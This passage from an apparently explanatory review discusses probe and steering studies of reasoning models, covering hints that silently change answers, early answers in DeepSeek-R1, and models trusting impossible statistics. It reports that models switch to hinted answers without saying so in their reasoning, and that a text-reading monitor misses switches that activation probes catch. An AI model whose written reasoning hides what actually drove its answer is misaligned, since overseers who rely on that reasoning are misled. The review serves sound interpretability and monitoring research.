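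These researchers left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only part of the network, which they thought called for a different technique. The other study's failure to steer this model may therefore be partly due to the steering method.

### Predicting a switch to a hinted answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. They labeled responses as motivated (the model switches to the hinted option), resistant (it keeps its own) or aligned (it would have chosen the hinted option anyway). They used a keyword search to remove most responses that openly mentioned the hint.

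Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from the other two kinds with an average AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. The researchers then took only the responses that ended in the hinted option and compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that read each full response and judged whether the hint had changed the answer. The probe applied before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama.

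This is good evidence that probes can use activations to detect switches that GPT-5 nano misses in the text. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5 nano had only instructions. A stronger model, or one trained on the same examples, might find more switches in the text.

The result also doesn't show that the model had already settled on the hinted answer. To separate motivated cases from aligned ones, a probe only needs to detect whether the hint agrees with the model's first guess. If the hint is B and the model's first guess is A, a final answer of B means the model switched. The probe could therefore be detecting a conflict that the model has not yet resolved.

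The labels are another weakness, because they come from one run of each prompt at temperature zero. Suppose B's share of the answers would change as follows if the researcher ran each prompt many times:

| Chance of B without the hint | Chance of B with the hint | Likely label from single runs |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 52% | Motivated |
| 5% | 95% | Motivated |
| 55% | 95% | Aligned |

The labels group the first two cases together, although the hint barely matters in the first and matters a great deal in the other two. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to recognise questions on which the model is undecided, since a small influence can change those answers. Wrong labels also limit the score a probe can reach. If one label in ten were wrong at random in each of two groups of equal size, a perfect probe would have an AUC of only 0.9. It would be better to run every prompt repeatedly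 with and without the hint, and train the probe to predict the change in B's share of the answers.

### Changes of mind in large reasoning models

A probe that reads a single token may fail when the reasoning is long. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, a benchmark with many recall questions, such a probe was right only 32% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Boppana and colleagues instead used an attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the text. The same kind of probe trained on random labels was right only 28% of the time, so the attention probe's complexity alone can't explain its accuracy.

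The probes showed the same difference between MMLU-Redux and the harder GPQA-Diamond as the forced answers did, and it was again clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS 120B.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. On a question about what people had meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to the eventual answer from the first step, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. If the researchers had looked only at the earlier steps, they might have concluded that the model had already settled on an answer.

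They also compared the probe's confidence with the moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. Such moments occurred in 2.0% of DeepSeek-R1's steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

Their abstract's claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong for a twofold difference. Difficulty could also explain much of the pattern, since hard questions would tend to cause both written doubts and changes in the probe's reading. The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift of at least 20 points as at other times, but not on GPQA-Diamond. The results for GPT-OSS also varied,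 and many of the patterns changed when the researchers altered the number of steps or the size of the shift. A response with a lot of backtracking is therefore more likely to contain real changes of mind, but a single "wait" does not show that one has just happened.

### Trust in a source before reasoning begins

Early processing can also affect how much weight a model gives to evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat with conflicting estimates from four sources and asked for a single figure. One source supported its claim about customer retention with a sample of 2,400 and a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. With a sample that size, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, so the reported one is impossibly narrow.

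When asked to review this claim by itself, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, however, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged over three subjects. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one of these impossible intervals suspicious but still decided to give the source significant weight.

To see where this went wrong, they trained probes on two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, at the last token of the prompt. A probe trained to distinguish suitable research methods from inappropriate jargon also worked on subjects it had not been trained on, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.92. A probe trained to distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models read a claim by itself, probes could usually detect whether the numbers were valid, although some predictions were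 reversed on a new subject. Information about the numbers therefore seems to have been available when the models checked one claim, but not when they combined several.

Written reasoning did not correct this. After the models reasoned, the score for numbers was still near chance, and the score for methods had fallen to 0.64 and 0.71. The models also responded to the impossible statistics in much the same way with reasoning on or off. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the processing before reasoning is enough to cause the problem, but they don't claim it is the actual cause when a model reasons at length. They also accept that the activations might encode the validity of the numbers in a form their probes missed.

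This is a failure to check evidence, not confirmation bias, because the models were not defending a stance of their own. But in a test of confirmation bias, a model may give one study too much weight because it is written in a scientific style, so the studies on both sides should describe their methods in equally professional language.

### Is a readable answer a settled one?

Activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt, apart from small rounding differences. If a model answers a prompt with A on 70% of runs and B on 30%, its activations before reasoning are the same on every run, so a probe will make the same prediction each time. The probe can at most detect a tendency toward one answer, and the final answer must depend on what happens later.

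The probe may also be reading something else about the question, such as its topic or difficulty. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe could read a problem's difficulty from the prompt, but surface features of the problem explained about half of the variation in its readings. When the researchers pushed a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction, the probe's readings in later layers changed but the length of the model's reasoning did not. There was therefore no sign that the model used this difficulty signal to decide how long to reason.

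A probe applied during the reasoning may detect whichever answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate that Qwen3.5-4B would name and another to predict its final answer. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, when guessing would give 19%. The second probe's accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the final answer in its conclusion to 86% one token before. A researcher who looked only at that last point could think the probe had detected a decision when the model was just preparing to write a word.

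The result was different for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions. Probes could predict the model's final answer before it had mentioned any option, and did so much better than they predicted which option it would mention next. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it was not simply working out the correct answer. The models, tasks and probes all differed between the two experiments, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference mattered. They recommend training both probes at the same points in the text and comparing them.

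A model may still revise a genuine early answer. Cox and colleagues could read models' early answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, but the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers when the researchers replaced their correct reasoning with a similar passage that implied the opposite. Information can also stay readable without determining the outcome. Mirtaheri and Belkin could identify the hinted option from Qwen's and Gemma's activations at the end of the reasoning with more than 86% accuracy, even when the models had not followed the hint.

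Steering can show that changing a pattern changes the answer, which a probe alone cannot. It does not show that the pattern normally determines the answer, because the change may be much larger than any that occurs naturally. Steering can also affect what the model writes next without affecting its conclusion. In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model named the substitute next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

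None of these steering experiments directly tests whether an early stance makes a model treat evidence unfairly. In the congestion-charge case, a researcher could push the activations towards "works" while the model reads the question, stop pushing before it reads the studies, and then compare favourable studies with reversed ones. As with a planted conclusion, if the model's reading were biased, reversing the studies would change the odds less. Random pushes of the same strength would show whether general disruption could produce the same result.

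Outsiders cannot run these internal tests on closed models, because the companies do not release the weights, the learned numbers needed to compute the activations. Pradhan and Goley tested the behaviour of Claude models and GPT-5.4, but had to use open models for their probes. Anthropic's researchers could trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer because they had access to their own model. Anyone else who suspects that a closed model reaches its answer early has to rely on its answers and whatever reasoning the company makes available.
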